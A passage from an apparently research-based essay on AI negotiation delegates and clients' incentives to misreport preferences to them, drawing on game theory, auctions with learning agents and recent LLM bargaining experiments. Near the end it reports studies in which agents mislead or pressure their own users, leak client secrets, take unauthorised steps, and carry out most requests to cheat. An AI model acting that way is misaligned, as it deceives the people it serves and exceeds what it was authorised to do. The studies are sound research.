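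In reply to Mailath and Postlewaite's result, Neeman argues that a better division of rights can make compulsion unnecessary, or at least limit it. Suppose the firm may run its factory at up to 40% of capacity, and any resident can veto more than that. Residents then don't know whether they will pay for less pollution or be paid to accept more, so they have reasons both to understate and to overstate how much the pollution bothers them. With a suitable limit, these reasons can offset each other, as they do for partners with equal shares.

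Neeman shows that in some cases any limit within a certain interval allows an efficient voluntary agreement, so lawmakers do not have to find the exact figure. For cases where no limit allows one, Neeman proposes compulsory arbitration, and argues that it needs only a "small" degree of coercion under the best limit. This is encouraging for factories, but everyone in the model agrees that pollution is bad, and money can compensate them for it. Somebody also has to set the limit before the bargaining starts, and for a powerful AI system, people would probably disagree about the limit as much as about the objectives.

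Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* raises a more serious moral objection to a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which delegates for billions of people negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. The disagreement point is a random dictator, so nobody can refuse an agreement and be left alone. This gives bargaining power to people who want others to suffer.

A commenter on the essay suggests that the problem could arise with just five people, if one of them is a sadist. Suppose he would inflict ten units of pain on each of the others if he won the draw. He has a one-in-five chance of winning, so each of the others would concede up to two units of pain for certain to avoid the draw. Someone who was not cruel could try to get other concessions by telling his delegate that he was a sadist, if the delegate passed on his report unchecked.

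Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He replied that it was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator, and added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not try to implement his proposal anyway.

Giving everyone a veto, with the absence of any AI system as the disagreement point, would protect the sadist's victims. But it would also let a fanatic who would rather have no AI than one that failed to punish heretics block any such system. Cederborg proposes a more limited protection that gives each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. She could then resist other people's wishes to hurt her without being able to block everything else. But if others can offer her something in return for her consent, she has the same reason as Neeman's residents to exaggerate how much she minds.

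## Misreporting to change how the other delegates behave

A false report to a loyal and confidential delegate can also change how the other side behaves, because the other side may see what kind of delegate it faces or learn this from experience. Anna's lie can then benefit her even though it makes her own delegate play worse, because Ben's delegate also plays differently. The case for being honest with such a delegate depends on the assumption that a false report changes only the client's own delegate.

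### Tying one's own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller has little reason to believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so $16,000 really is his limit. If the seller sees the bet and would rather sell at that price than keep the house, she has to give in.

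A representative can serve the same purpose. Schelling's example is an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, provided the other side can see this. A buyer could get the same effect by telling his delegate that the house is worth only $16,000 to him. The delegate would then sincerely refuse to pay $18,000. A loyal delegate that knew the truth would agree to pay $18,000, and a seller who knew this could hold out for that price.

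This tactic carries two risks. If the seller has meanwhile committed to accepting no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though any price in between would have suited them both. The seller may also be able to undo the buyer's commitment. Schelling points out that she could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. Similarly, she could ask the delegate to check with its client, who would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house.

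### Tough managers and tough negotiators

Economists in the 1980s applied Schelling's idea to firms whose owners hire managers. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, recounts John Vickers's 1985 result that an owner would prefer to base the manager's pay on the firm's relative profit rather than its absolute profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd study owners who reward managers for sales as well as profit. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a manager with such a contract produces more than one who cares only about profit. Rivals who know about the contract cut back, which benefits the owner. But when every owner offers such a contract, they all earn less than if their managers had maximised profit.

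The direction of the distortion depends on whether firms compete over quantities or prices. If they set prices for somewhat different products, owners make their managers less aggressive. Sklivas (1987) found that delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

In Segendorff's own bargaining model, two nations each divide one unit of resources between their own health care and carbon emissions cuts that benefit both nations. A leader's utility is the two nations' total spending on emissions cuts plus 0.2 times the natural logarithm of her own nation's health care spending. Each leader may appoint a delegate who gives health care a different weight than she does, and the delegates then reach the Nash bargaining solution for their own preferences. Appointing a delegate who cares more about health care has the same effect as exaggerating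 to an obedient delegate how much she cares about it.

Segendorff compares delegates who only negotiate with delegates who also decide what their nation spends if the talks fail. The table gives the equilibrium results.

| Arrangement | Delegates' weight on health care | Each nation's spending on emissions | Each leader's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders negotiate in person | none appointed | 0.90 | 1.340 |
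| Delegates negotiate, leaders decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| No negotiations | none appointed | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Delegates negotiate and decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Delegates with full authority leave both leaders worse off than if the nations had never negotiated. Each leader still has a reason to appoint one, because a delegate who gives health care a weight of 0.5 would spend little on cutting emissions if the talks failed. Failure would then be worse for the other side, so it concedes more. If only one leader appoints such a delegate and the other negotiates in person, the first gets 1.38 and the second 1.10.

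Segendorff also cites a 1989 model by S. R. Jones, in which delegates divide two private goods. In that model, choosing delegates never makes both clients better off than if they negotiated for themselves.

### When the other side cannot see the instructions

In these models, each side knows what the other side's delegate wants. If Anna instead instructs a loyal delegate in secret, changing her instructions cannot change Ben's behaviour. She again does best to be honest, and Ben can work this out.

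Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues on this basis that secret contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game. The result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and that client and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. A contract designed only to motivate an agent or share risk with him may then make him tougher as a side effect. AI delegates need no wages for their effort, so this exception may matter less for them.

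*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) finds that hiring a delegate can be a commitment even if the delegate's contract is secret. Suppose Chloe can offer Ben either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if he refuses. Ben would accept $1, so she offers $1. If Chloe can see that Ben has hired a delegate whose contract rewards it for refusing $1, she offers $5.

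Now suppose Chloe can see that Ben has hired a delegate but not what is in the contract. In some equilibria he does not hire one and gets $1. In others he hires one that is probably tough and gets $5, minus the cost of hiring. Koçkesen and Ok consider only the second kind reasonable. Ben is unlikely to pay for a delegate that accepts $1, since he could accept it himself for free, so hiring one suggests that it is tough. This inference would be much weaker if everyone used cheap AI delegates for convenience.

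Koçkesen and Ok assume that Ben and his delegate cannot renegotiate once the game begins. The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal met a similar condition, because they haggled without consulting the employees again. But no agent could directly see another's instructions, so an employee who inflated a minimum price could lose a sale without gaining any credibility.

### Delegates that can inspect one another

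Some proposals have AI delegates bargain inside a simulation, where a designer could let them read one another's code and goals. This would not expose lies that people tell their own delegates. If Ben's delegate inspected Anna's, it would learn what she had told her delegate, which may not be what she wants. If she had lied, the inspection would confirm that her delegate sincerely believes the lie.

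Suppose Anna and Ben are again dividing the robot's ten hours, and two honest delegates would agree on five hours each. Anna tells her delegate that anything under seven hours would be worse than returning the robot. Ben's delegate sees that Anna's will never accept less, so if Ben has been honest, his delegate settles for three. If he has told the same lie, the delegates cannot agree, and Anna and Ben both get nothing.

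| | Ben is honest | Ben demands seven |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is honest | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Anna demands seven | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each wants to lie if the other is honest, and to be honest if the other lies. If they instruct their delegates without knowing what the other has said, and value each hour equally, then in one equilibrium each lies with a probability of 40%. The bargain then fails 16% of the time, and each gets 4.2 hours on average instead of five. If Anna can instruct her delegate first and Ben can see that she has, she gets seven hours.

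Inspection can also help people cooperate. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats a delegate with irreversible instructions as a commitment device, and considers commitments that depend on what the other side commits to. Anna's delegate might agree to an equal split with any delegate that does the same, and insist on seven hours otherwise. Segendorff describes a result by Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai that any cooperative outcome of the original bargain can become the only equilibrium if clients can choose from a broad class of visible contracts. A designer would still have to settle which of these outcomes people should aim for, and people would disagree about that for the same reasons as before.

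### Agents that learn from experience

The other side does not need to inspect a delegate if it can learn how the delegate behaves. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people whose software agents play the same game many times. Their typical example is an advertiser who enters a few figures, such as the value of a click, on a website, and the website's agent then bids in a long series of auctions.

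The agents in their model minimise *regret*. After T rounds, an agent's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round and what it actually earned:

R = [the largest Σ u(a, bₜ) over actions a] − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t, bₜ is the others' actions in that round, and each sum runs over all T rounds. An agent is regret-minimising if R/T approaches zero as T grows. (Dube's within-range regret instead compares moves that different reports would produce.) One method, *multiplicative weights*, chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight, and after each round increases the weights of actions that would have done better.

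This measure takes the others' past actions as given, so it doesn't account for how they would have reacted if the agent had behaved differently. A client can exploit those reactions by misreporting. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore describe a *meta-game* among the clients. Each client chooses what to report, the agents play according to the reports, and each client receives the long-run average utility given by its true preferences. They call the meta-game manipulation-free if honest reporting is an equilibrium.

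Kolumbus and Nisan's theorems cover games in which all regret-minimising agents end up with the same average pattern of play. They prove that in other games, the average play of some regret-minimising agents never converges.

### Two firms that understate their costs

In their market example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus the total quantity they produce. Each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. Each firm reports a cost to its agent, which learns how much to produce. If the reported costs are x and y, and both firms produce something, the first firm's output approaches (1 + y − 2x)/3 and the price approaches (1 + x + y)/3. The first firm's true profit is then

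(1 + y − 2x)/3 × ((1 + x + y)/3 − 1/2).

The first firm's payoff is largest when it reports x = (2 − y)/4, where y is the second firm's report. If the second firm honestly reports 1/2, the first does best to report 3/8. When both firms respond to each other in this way, each reports 2/5.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
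| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

The first firm's lie makes its agent produce too much. If the second firm had kept its output at 1/6, the first would have earned only 1/48, less than it earns by being honest. But the second firm's agent learns that the price has fallen and reduces its output to 1/8, which raises the first firm's profit to 1/32. If both firms lie this way, neither gains this advantage and both produce too much. If both instead overstated their costs as 5/8, each would earn 1/32, but either could then earn more by reporting a lower cost.

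In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners can achieve the same distortion with a contract. A manager who gives profit a weight of 80% and sales a weight of 20% behaves exactly like an agent who believes the cost is 2/5 when it is 1/2. Secrecy doesn't protect the firms here, despite Katz's argument about secret contracts, because the rival's agent responds to the price and doesn't need to see the report.

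Kolumbus and Nisan show that with two firms of this type, honesty is an equilibrium only if neither firm has production costs or at least one would produce nothing when both are honest. Misreporting never raises the price, so buyers are no worse off. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes drive the rival out of the market by understating its own costs, and it then earns at least as much as if both had been honest.

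This is consistent with the argument about loyal delegates. A delegate that planned optimally for the whole series of rounds would foresee that its rival will adapt. It could produce 1/4 every time without being told a false cost, and its honest client would earn the same 1/32. Regret-minimising agents lack this foresight, and clients lie to make up for it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) reports that against a common type of learner, a strategic player can earn even more than it could by committing to a strategy in advance. But if both sides had such foresight, neither would simply adapt to the other.

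### Dominant strategies and opposing interests

A client can gain even if one action is best for her whatever the other side does. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, Anna's true payoffs are:

| | Ben's agent plays left | Ben's agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's agent plays top | 1 | 3 |
| Anna's agent plays bottom | 2 | 4 |

She always earns one more from bottom than from top. Ben prefers left if her agent plays bottom and right if it plays top. If both users report their preferences honestly, her agent learns to play bottom, his agent learns to play left, and she gets 2.

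Suppose Anna tells her agent that top and left together are worth 5 to her instead of 1. On average, her agent then plays top half the time and Ben's plays left only a quarter of the time. Her true average payoff rises to 3, and approaches 3.5 as she exaggerates further. If Ben also manipulates his agent, they can approach an outcome in which she gets 3 and he gets 4, which is better for both than being honest. Without lying, Anna could have secured the same outcome by publicly committing to top and letting Ben respond.

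Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that a player with a dominant strategy has an incentive to manipulate her agent if she would get a different outcome by committing first and can misreport enough of her payoffs.

Distortion cancels out in games where the two sides' interests are opposed. Suppose Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they differ. However, Anna gets 2 instead of 1 if both show heads, and Ben gets 3 instead of 1 if he shows heads and she shows tails, though the loser still loses only 1. With honest reports, their agents earn Anna 1/5 and Ben 1/3 per round on average.

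If Anna claims that two heads are worth only 1 to her, Ben's agent ends up showing heads half the time instead of 40% of the time, and her average payoff rises to 1/3. Ben can also gain by lying. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, she reports 3 instead of 2 and he reports 1/3 instead of 3, but their true average payoffs are again 1/5 for her and 1/3 for him. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in two-action games of this kind, both clients always earn in equilibrium what they would have earned by being honest.

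### The auction reversal

Learning agents also reverse a standard result about auctions. If a delegate bids the value its client reports, honesty is optimal when the winner pays the second-highest bid, but not when the winner pays her own bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, find the opposite for agents that learn to bid over a long series of auctions.

Suppose two agents use multiplicative weights in a second-price auction, with reported values of 1 and 0.5. The agent with the higher value soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. From then on, the losing agent earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to settle on 0.5. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, and the winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

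Suppose Anna's true value is 0.4 and Ben honestly reports 0.5. If Anna is also honest, she always loses. If she claims a value of 1, she always wins and pays 0.27, so she gains about 0.13 each time, even though Ben values the object more. The more she exaggerates, the lower the price, because Ben's agent wins less often early on and so has fewer chances to learn that high bids are useful.

In a first-price auction, the winning agent pays its own bid, so it tries to bid less. But if its bid falls below 0.5, Ben's agent can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. The price therefore settles at about 0.5, as if the winner paid the second-highest value.

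| Anna's average gain (true value 0.4, Ben reports 0.5) | She reports 0.4 | She reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | 0 | about 0.13 |
| Winner pays her own bid | 0 | about −0.10 |

Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two *mean-based* agents, which rarely choose actions that have done clearly worse in the past. The proof assumes that the agents' average behaviour settles down, as it did in the simulations. It also assumes that the clients' values stay the same from one auction to the next, which is often unrealistic.

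Clients can sometimes gain by misreporting under first-price rules. In a version with two advertising slots, where the second attracts half as many clicks as the first, one client exaggerates as much as possible in equilibrium and the other understates somewhat. The auctioneer's share of the total value drops from 31% with honest reports to 11%.

### Can learning rules resist manipulation?

One possible remedy for the second-price auction is to make the agents explore for longer. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which all agents bid at random for long enough that they then learn to bid their reported values, which restores the incentive to report honestly. The losing agent takes part in enough auctions during the random phase to learn that its highest bid is best, and it keeps making that bid afterward.

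However, clients may have other ways to influence the agents. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) lets clients offer payments that depend on how the agents play. In a second-price auction, the client with the highest value could pay her rivals' agents to bid less. The paper proves that if the two highest values differ, at least one client always has a reason to introduce payments, whichever regret-minimising agents are used.

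More recent work suggests that a general remedy may be hard to find. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) considers agents that learn only from their own actions and payoffs. If all but one follow a particular learning rule, the remaining agent can use a different rule to steer the group towards the outcomes it likes best. The paper also proves that no rule of this type can both meet one further condition and guarantee, in every finite game where the players affect one another, that nobody gains by switching. The proof considers an agent that follows the common rule but with altered payoffs, as a delegate does when its client misreports.

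How fast an agent adapts may also matter. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) simulates a choice among pricing agents that learn by trial and error. For some initial strategies, faster learning tended to benefit the opponent more. The paper interprets this as an opportunity for cooperation, but a client could also see it as a chance to exploit an opponent that adapts quickly.

Language models could respond to a stubborn opponent within a single conversation, without thousands of rounds of practice. Dube's auction tests don't show whether clients could exploit this, because the rival's bids came from a fixed range and did not depend on how the model played. Researchers could test this by giving one model a false account of its client's limits and measuring whether the opposing model makes better offers.

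## Misreporting to a delegate that is bound by rules or leaks secrets

A client can gain by lying to her delegate, even if nobody else reacts to the lie, when a rule keeps the delegate from making its best move. In Dube's example of a limited delegate, the best bid is half of what the item is worth to the client, but a rule caps bids at 40% of the value she reports. If the item is worth 200 to her and she says so, the delegate bids 80 instead of 100. If she reports 250, the cap rises to 100 and the delegate bids 100, which is the best bid for her true value.

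### What a limit cannot combine

The cap in this example does not put the best bid out of reach. It only changes what the client has to say to get it. Dube proves a general result about limits that can take moves away from a delegate but cannot give it new ones. Suppose that, of all the moves a client could get from her delegate without the limit, one is better for her than the rest. A limit then cannot do all of the following:

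1. displace the best move, so that an honest report no longer leads to it
2. keep an honest report optimal
3. leave the best move reachable through some report

To see why, suppose that honesty is optimal and the best move is still reachable. The limit adds no new moves, so that move is still better for the client than any alternative. Because honesty is optimal, an honest report must get her that move, which means the limit has not displaced it.

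The table shows the effect of three limits in the earlier first-price auction, where the client values the item at 200 and her delegate aims to bid half the reported value. The sliding cap, which Dube uses in experiments, keeps the first 40 of a bid and removes 60% of the rest.

| Limit | Bid if she is honest | Average earnings | Best report | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.3 | 200 | 33.3 |
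| At most 40% of the reported value | 80 | 32.0 | 250 | 33.3 |
| Sliding cap | 64 | 29.0 | 380 | 33.3 |
| Never more than 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 200 | 21.3 |

Under the 40% cap and the sliding cap, the client can exaggerate to recover everything the cap makes her lose. Under the fixed cap of 40, she has no reason to lie, because no report would get her a higher bid, but she loses 12 on average. An honest client could recover her loss from a limit only by lying, if at all. According to Dube, a designer can choose which form the loss takes but not its total.

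### Altering a move after the delegate has chosen it

The sliding cap gives the client a reason to lie because the software applies it after the delegate has chosen a bid. Since the delegates in Dube's experiments never bid more than 300, the cap allows final bids of up to 144, including 100. A delegate that chose among the final bids would pick 100, and an honest client could not do better. But this delegate chooses 100 before the cap is applied, and the software then lowers the bid to 64.

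Dube's argument about loyal delegates implies that honesty stays optimal if the delegate itself picks the best permitted move and the client's report does not affect which moves are permitted. The 40% cap does not meet the second condition, because a larger report permits larger bids. Even a delegate that chose the best bid under that cap would bid only 80 for an honest client, and she would still gain by reporting 250.

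A delegate also needs some skill to work within a limit. When Dube told five models the formula for the sliding cap, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted for it almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, so their clients had more to gain by lying than when the models did not know about the cap. The models' mostly good choices from a menu of bids, described earlier, are weak evidence about such limits, because the menu always included half the reported value and so did not restrict an honest client.

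### Twenty-five models under a cap

In the main experiment, Dube applied the sliding cap to the first-price bids of the 25 language models mentioned earlier, which came from five providers. The models' instructions did not mention the cap. Dube then calculated which report would have been best for clients with true values between 100 and 300.

With every model, clients who reported honestly earned less than they could have by misreporting. For the seventeen models that bid half the reported value, the average loss from honesty was 5.79, about 15% of the most a client could have earned without a cap. The best report was on average 1.76 times the true value. This ratio rose with the item's value, from 1.25 at 100 to 2 at 250 and 300.

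Dube also tested five of the models in a second-price auction, where they bid the reported value and an honest report would have been best without a cap. With the cap, the best report averaged 1.54 times the true value, so the cap alone created the incentive to lie.

The experiment is better evidence for the theorem's arithmetic than for how real safeguards work. Dube chose a cap under which the best bid is still possible for nearly every value, so any model that bid sensibly had to show the effect. A real safeguard may be a refusal instead of a formula, and there may be no report that gets the client her best move. Dube lists measuring the effect from a model's own refusals as an open problem. A real rule may also exist to protect someone else, in which case the client's loss may be intended. The experiment had no human clients, so it shows that lying would benefit a client under this cap,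 but not whether anyone would lie.

### Duties to the other side

Rules for bargaining delegates may well concern honesty and fairness rather than the size of bids. In the earlier example, Chloe's bicycle is worth $40 to her and $60 to Ben, and each knows only that the other's value is between $0 and $100. Suppose a rule requires their delegates to tell each other truthfully what their clients have reported and to set the price halfway between the two reports. The delegates then have nothing to decide, so the clients bluff instead, by misreporting their values to their own delegates. Chloe reports $52 and Ben reports $48, and the sale falls through as before, even though both delegates were honest.

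A milder rule would forbid false statements but allow silence. Ben's delegate could then offer $48 without claiming that he can't pay more, so the rule wouldn't hurt Ben if the delegates only exchanged offers. But suppose they can also talk, and delegates always say so when $48 is their client's limit. If Ben's delegate avoids the question, Chloe's delegate will suspect that Ben would pay more. Ben could prevent this by telling his delegate that $48 is his limit, which it could then repeat without breaking the rule. The more reliably honest his delegate is, the more this lie helps him, because Chloe's delegate has more reason to believe it.

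A duty of fairness has the same weakness if it depends on what the client reports. Suppose Chloe's delegate has learned that Ben would pay up to $60, and it must propose the price that splits the gain equally. If she honestly reports that the bicycle is worth $40 to her, it proposes $50, but if she reports $50, it proposes $55. A fixed rule, such as never asking more than $50 for a used bicycle, would give her no reason to lie to a delegate that got her the best deal the rule allowed. But fixed rules are crude, and this one would prevent a sale between an owner who values her bicycle at $70 and a buyer who would pay $90.

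A rule can also make people worse off even if it only forbids an option they seem unlikely to choose. In an example from Dube, two people each choose between a joint project and a safe option. Each gets 4 if both choose the project, but someone who chooses it alone gets nothing. The safe option always gives 3. A rule against joint projects removes the equilibrium in which both choose the project and get 4. The rule would seem harmless if each person thought the other was equally likely to choose either option, because both would then prefer the safe one.

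### Delegates that reveal what their clients would accept

A delegate that cannot keep a secret also gives its client a reason to lie. Suppose Ben's delegate always reveals the most he said he would pay, and Chloe's delegate demands exactly that. If Ben honestly reports $60, he either pays $60 or goes without the bicycle, so he gains nothing. If he reports $30, he gets the bicycle 30% of the time and gains $30 when he does, or $9 on average. Against this opponent, his delegate is no better than one that bids whatever he reports.

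In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how often language models leak in this way. Seventeen open-weight models each negotiated for a simulated client in 1,435 scenarios, over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each model was told the worst terms its client would accept. The models revealed this limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. One told an internet provider that its client would file a complaint unless she received a credit of at least $145, and she received exactly $145.

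The opponent in Liu's test was a program that offered exactly the revealed limit and then stopped conceding. Against it, a simple rule-based agent secured 70% of the available gain, but nothing once Liu added one sentence revealing the limit. Liu also added such a sentence to the opening messages of two language models. When the models would otherwise have kept the secret and the deal still went through, their clients lost about 30% of the available gain.

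A client of a leaky model could therefore have gained by claiming to need better terms than she did, as long as the other side could still meet them. But Liu did not test false limits, and deliberately made the opponent harsher than today's language models.

Today's models can be bad at exploiting the other side's limit even when they know it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries, with the same model playing buyer and seller. Buyers got between 40% and 53% of the gain from trade when neither side knew the other's limit, and between 58% and 70% when the seller knew the buyer's limit. Their share rose with all five models. The informed sellers made misleading claims but still conceded towards the buyers' ambitious offers.

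A leak would not have hurt these models' clients, so the risk of one gave the clients no reason to lie. That could change as developers train models to bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training models for profit made them stronger negotiators but less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, bargaining became more aggressive and total gains fell.

Preventing leaks can make a delegate less useful. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in conversations where another party pressed them for their client's secrets or for concessions. Nine leaked in 12% of the main tests. Three others leaked in only 3% but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67%. Special instructions and extra training reduced one problem but worsened the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates by phone.

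A delegate can also reveal its client's limit through its pattern of concessions, without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent with a secret budget of $3,000 for health insurance. The agent makes large concessions early and then almost none, which allows the insurer to guess the budget. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, randomising the agent's concessions made such guesses 43–50% less accurate. A loyal delegate would consider what its moves reveal, but one that always concedes in the same way gives its client a reason to report a smaller budget than her real one.

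### Whether agents make the most of an honest report

House sellers have long had a reason to inflate their minimum price if they suspect their agent cares more about closing the deal than about the price. Some language models show a similar weakness. In Liu's test, the most successful model secured only about a third of the available gain. Depending on the model, 1% to 26% of negotiations ended in a deal worse than the client's limit. Across all models, 48% of agreements involved a leak, an unauthorised step or terms the client would have rejected. Overstating a limit might help with a model that respects the limit but settles too close to it, and would help less with one that ignores limits altogether.

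A client may get the same result without lying by giving more demanding instructions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that received a full description of their client's preferences with agents that had to consult a user, played by another language model. Across 11,200 negotiations with eight models, the agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. A user who took part only in the opening consultation raised earnings by 7%, and one who sent only neutral messages did not raise them. The gains came from games about a price or a division of money or contract terms, with none in the two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods.

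The user knew no more about the client's preferences than the description contained, so the agents had evidently not made the most of an honest report. But Pan and colleagues did not test whether misreporting would have earned more than reporting honestly and pushing for a better deal. They also found that in 14.3% of games, agents misled or unduly pressured their own users, for example by claiming that the other side had made a better offer than it had. A client who relies on such an agent to tell her how the bargaining is going may misjudge which lie would help her.

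### What people tell their agents to do

All of this evidence concerns whether clients would gain by lying. Experiments with human clients show that people instruct their agents in very different ways, but they don't show that people lie to their agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated with one another.

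People also adjust their prompts to get better results. In a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants repeatedly refined the prompts for their agents, which took part in about 120,000 negotiations. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same competition and reports that warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value. But warmth and dominance are tactics, and a client can ask for either without misreporting her preferences.

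Better evidence on dishonesty comes from outside bargaining. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. About 95% were honest when they reported ten rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest when they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train it, and about 15% when they set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

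These participants asked their machines to lie for them, rather than lying to the machines. In a later experiment with written instructions, Köbis and colleagues found that three of the four language models they tested, all since superseded, carried out 98% of requests to cheat as much as possible. About half of the human agents who received such requests refused.

A client with such a compliant delegate can openly tell it to bluff. If the delegate's duty of honesty prevents that, the client must either accept a worse deal or deceive the delegate. The die-roll results suggest that many people would hesitate to state a false figure, even if they would gain from it. They might be less reluctant to exaggerate on a vague scale, such as a slider for how much something matters to them. But the participants could earn at most 60 cents from their ten rolls, and people may be less scrupulous when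 more money is at stake, as in the sale of a house.

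## Inferring preferences from behaviour instead of asking

If a delegate ignored what its client said and learned her preferences from her behaviour, she could not mislead it with false statements. Suppose Anna's and Ben's delegates use the hours each client now spends in the kitchen to infer how much that client wants the robot to cook. Anna could no longer get more cooking by exaggerating how much she wants it. But once she knew how the inference worked, she could misreport her preferences through her behaviour, by spending more time in the kitchen.

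Gibbard's theorem applies to behaviour as well as stated preferences, provided people care about their actions only as a means to an outcome. But people often care about the actions themselves, which makes faking a preference through behaviour more burdensome than lying about it. Anna can claim in a second that she loves home cooking, but to act as if she did, she would have to spend her evenings cooking.

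The case for being honest with a loyal and confidential delegate also applies to behaviour. If the delegate makes the best move for the preferences it infers from Anna's actions, misleading it makes it pursue preferences she doesn't have. She has a reason to act as if her preferences were different if a formula determines the outcome directly from her inferred preferences, if rules constrain her delegate, or if the other side also observes her behaviour.

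### The cost of acting out of character

Let t be the number of hours a week Anna would cook if nobody drew any conclusions from it, and a the number she actually cooks. Suppose each extra hour of inferred preference gets her a bargain worth k more to her, and acting out of character costs her (a − t)²/2. If the inference rises by one hour for each hour she cooks, her net gain from posing is

k(a − t) − (a − t)²/2.

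This is largest at a = t + k. If t is 4 and k is 2, she cooks for six hours. A delegate that treated six hours as her true preference would overestimate it by two hours, and she would gain 4 and lose 2.

If k is 2 for everyone and the delegate knows this, it can subtract two from the six hours Anna cooks and correctly infer that she wants four. But she still has to cook for six, because if she cooked for four, the delegate would conclude that she wanted two. Everyone loses k²/2, which is 2 here, and nobody gains an advantage.

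In practice, k differs between people and is private. It is higher for someone who has more at stake in the bargain, more time to spare or fewer scruples. Frankel and Kartik study a model of this kind in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), in which an observer sees only the act and cannot tell how much of it is posing. If Anna cooks for six hours, she may love cooking and have little to gain from posing, or she may care little for cooking and have a lot to gain. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives an example from credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their scores by spreading their spending over several cards, although this makes them no less likely to default.

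The more weight a delegate puts on behaviour, the more people pose. If the delegate's estimate rises by b hours for each hour Anna cooks, she cooks for t + bk hours. The table assumes t and k are unrelated and have the same variance across people, and that the delegate subtracts the average amount of posing. The error is the average squared error, as a percentage of what it would be if the delegate assumed everyone had average preferences.

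| Weight on behaviour (b) | Error | Cost of posing, relative to full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore behaviour) | 100% | 0% |
| 1 (full weight) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.68 (best weight for the behaviour it produces) | 32% | 47% |
| 0.59 (smallest error) | 29% | 35% |

In this example, giving behaviour full weight is as bad as ignoring it. A delegate that kept revising the weight to fit new data would settle at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik prove that an observer who uses a linear rule like this one can do better by committing to a lower weight, because people then pose less. The commitment is hard to keep because, once people pose less in response to a weight of 0.59, the delegate would get the best estimate by using 0.74 instead.

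Even the best weight treats some people unfairly. Someone who truly wants one hour more than average gets credit for only 0.59 of that hour. Someone with average preferences whose k is one unit above average gets credit for 0.35 hours that she doesn't want.

Behaviour is also harder to keep confidential than a statement. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik find that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. If Ben's delegate can see how often Anna cooks, she may change how often she does it to influence that delegate, and so mislead her own delegate too, even if hers is loyal.

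### Making false behaviour expensive

A large enough personal loss from acting out false preferences can remove the incentive to do so. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want and then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. People who care only about the robot's later actions have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. For one common family of learning methods, a computer can quickly find the exaggeration that benefits a person most, so computational difficulty does not prevent this manipulation.

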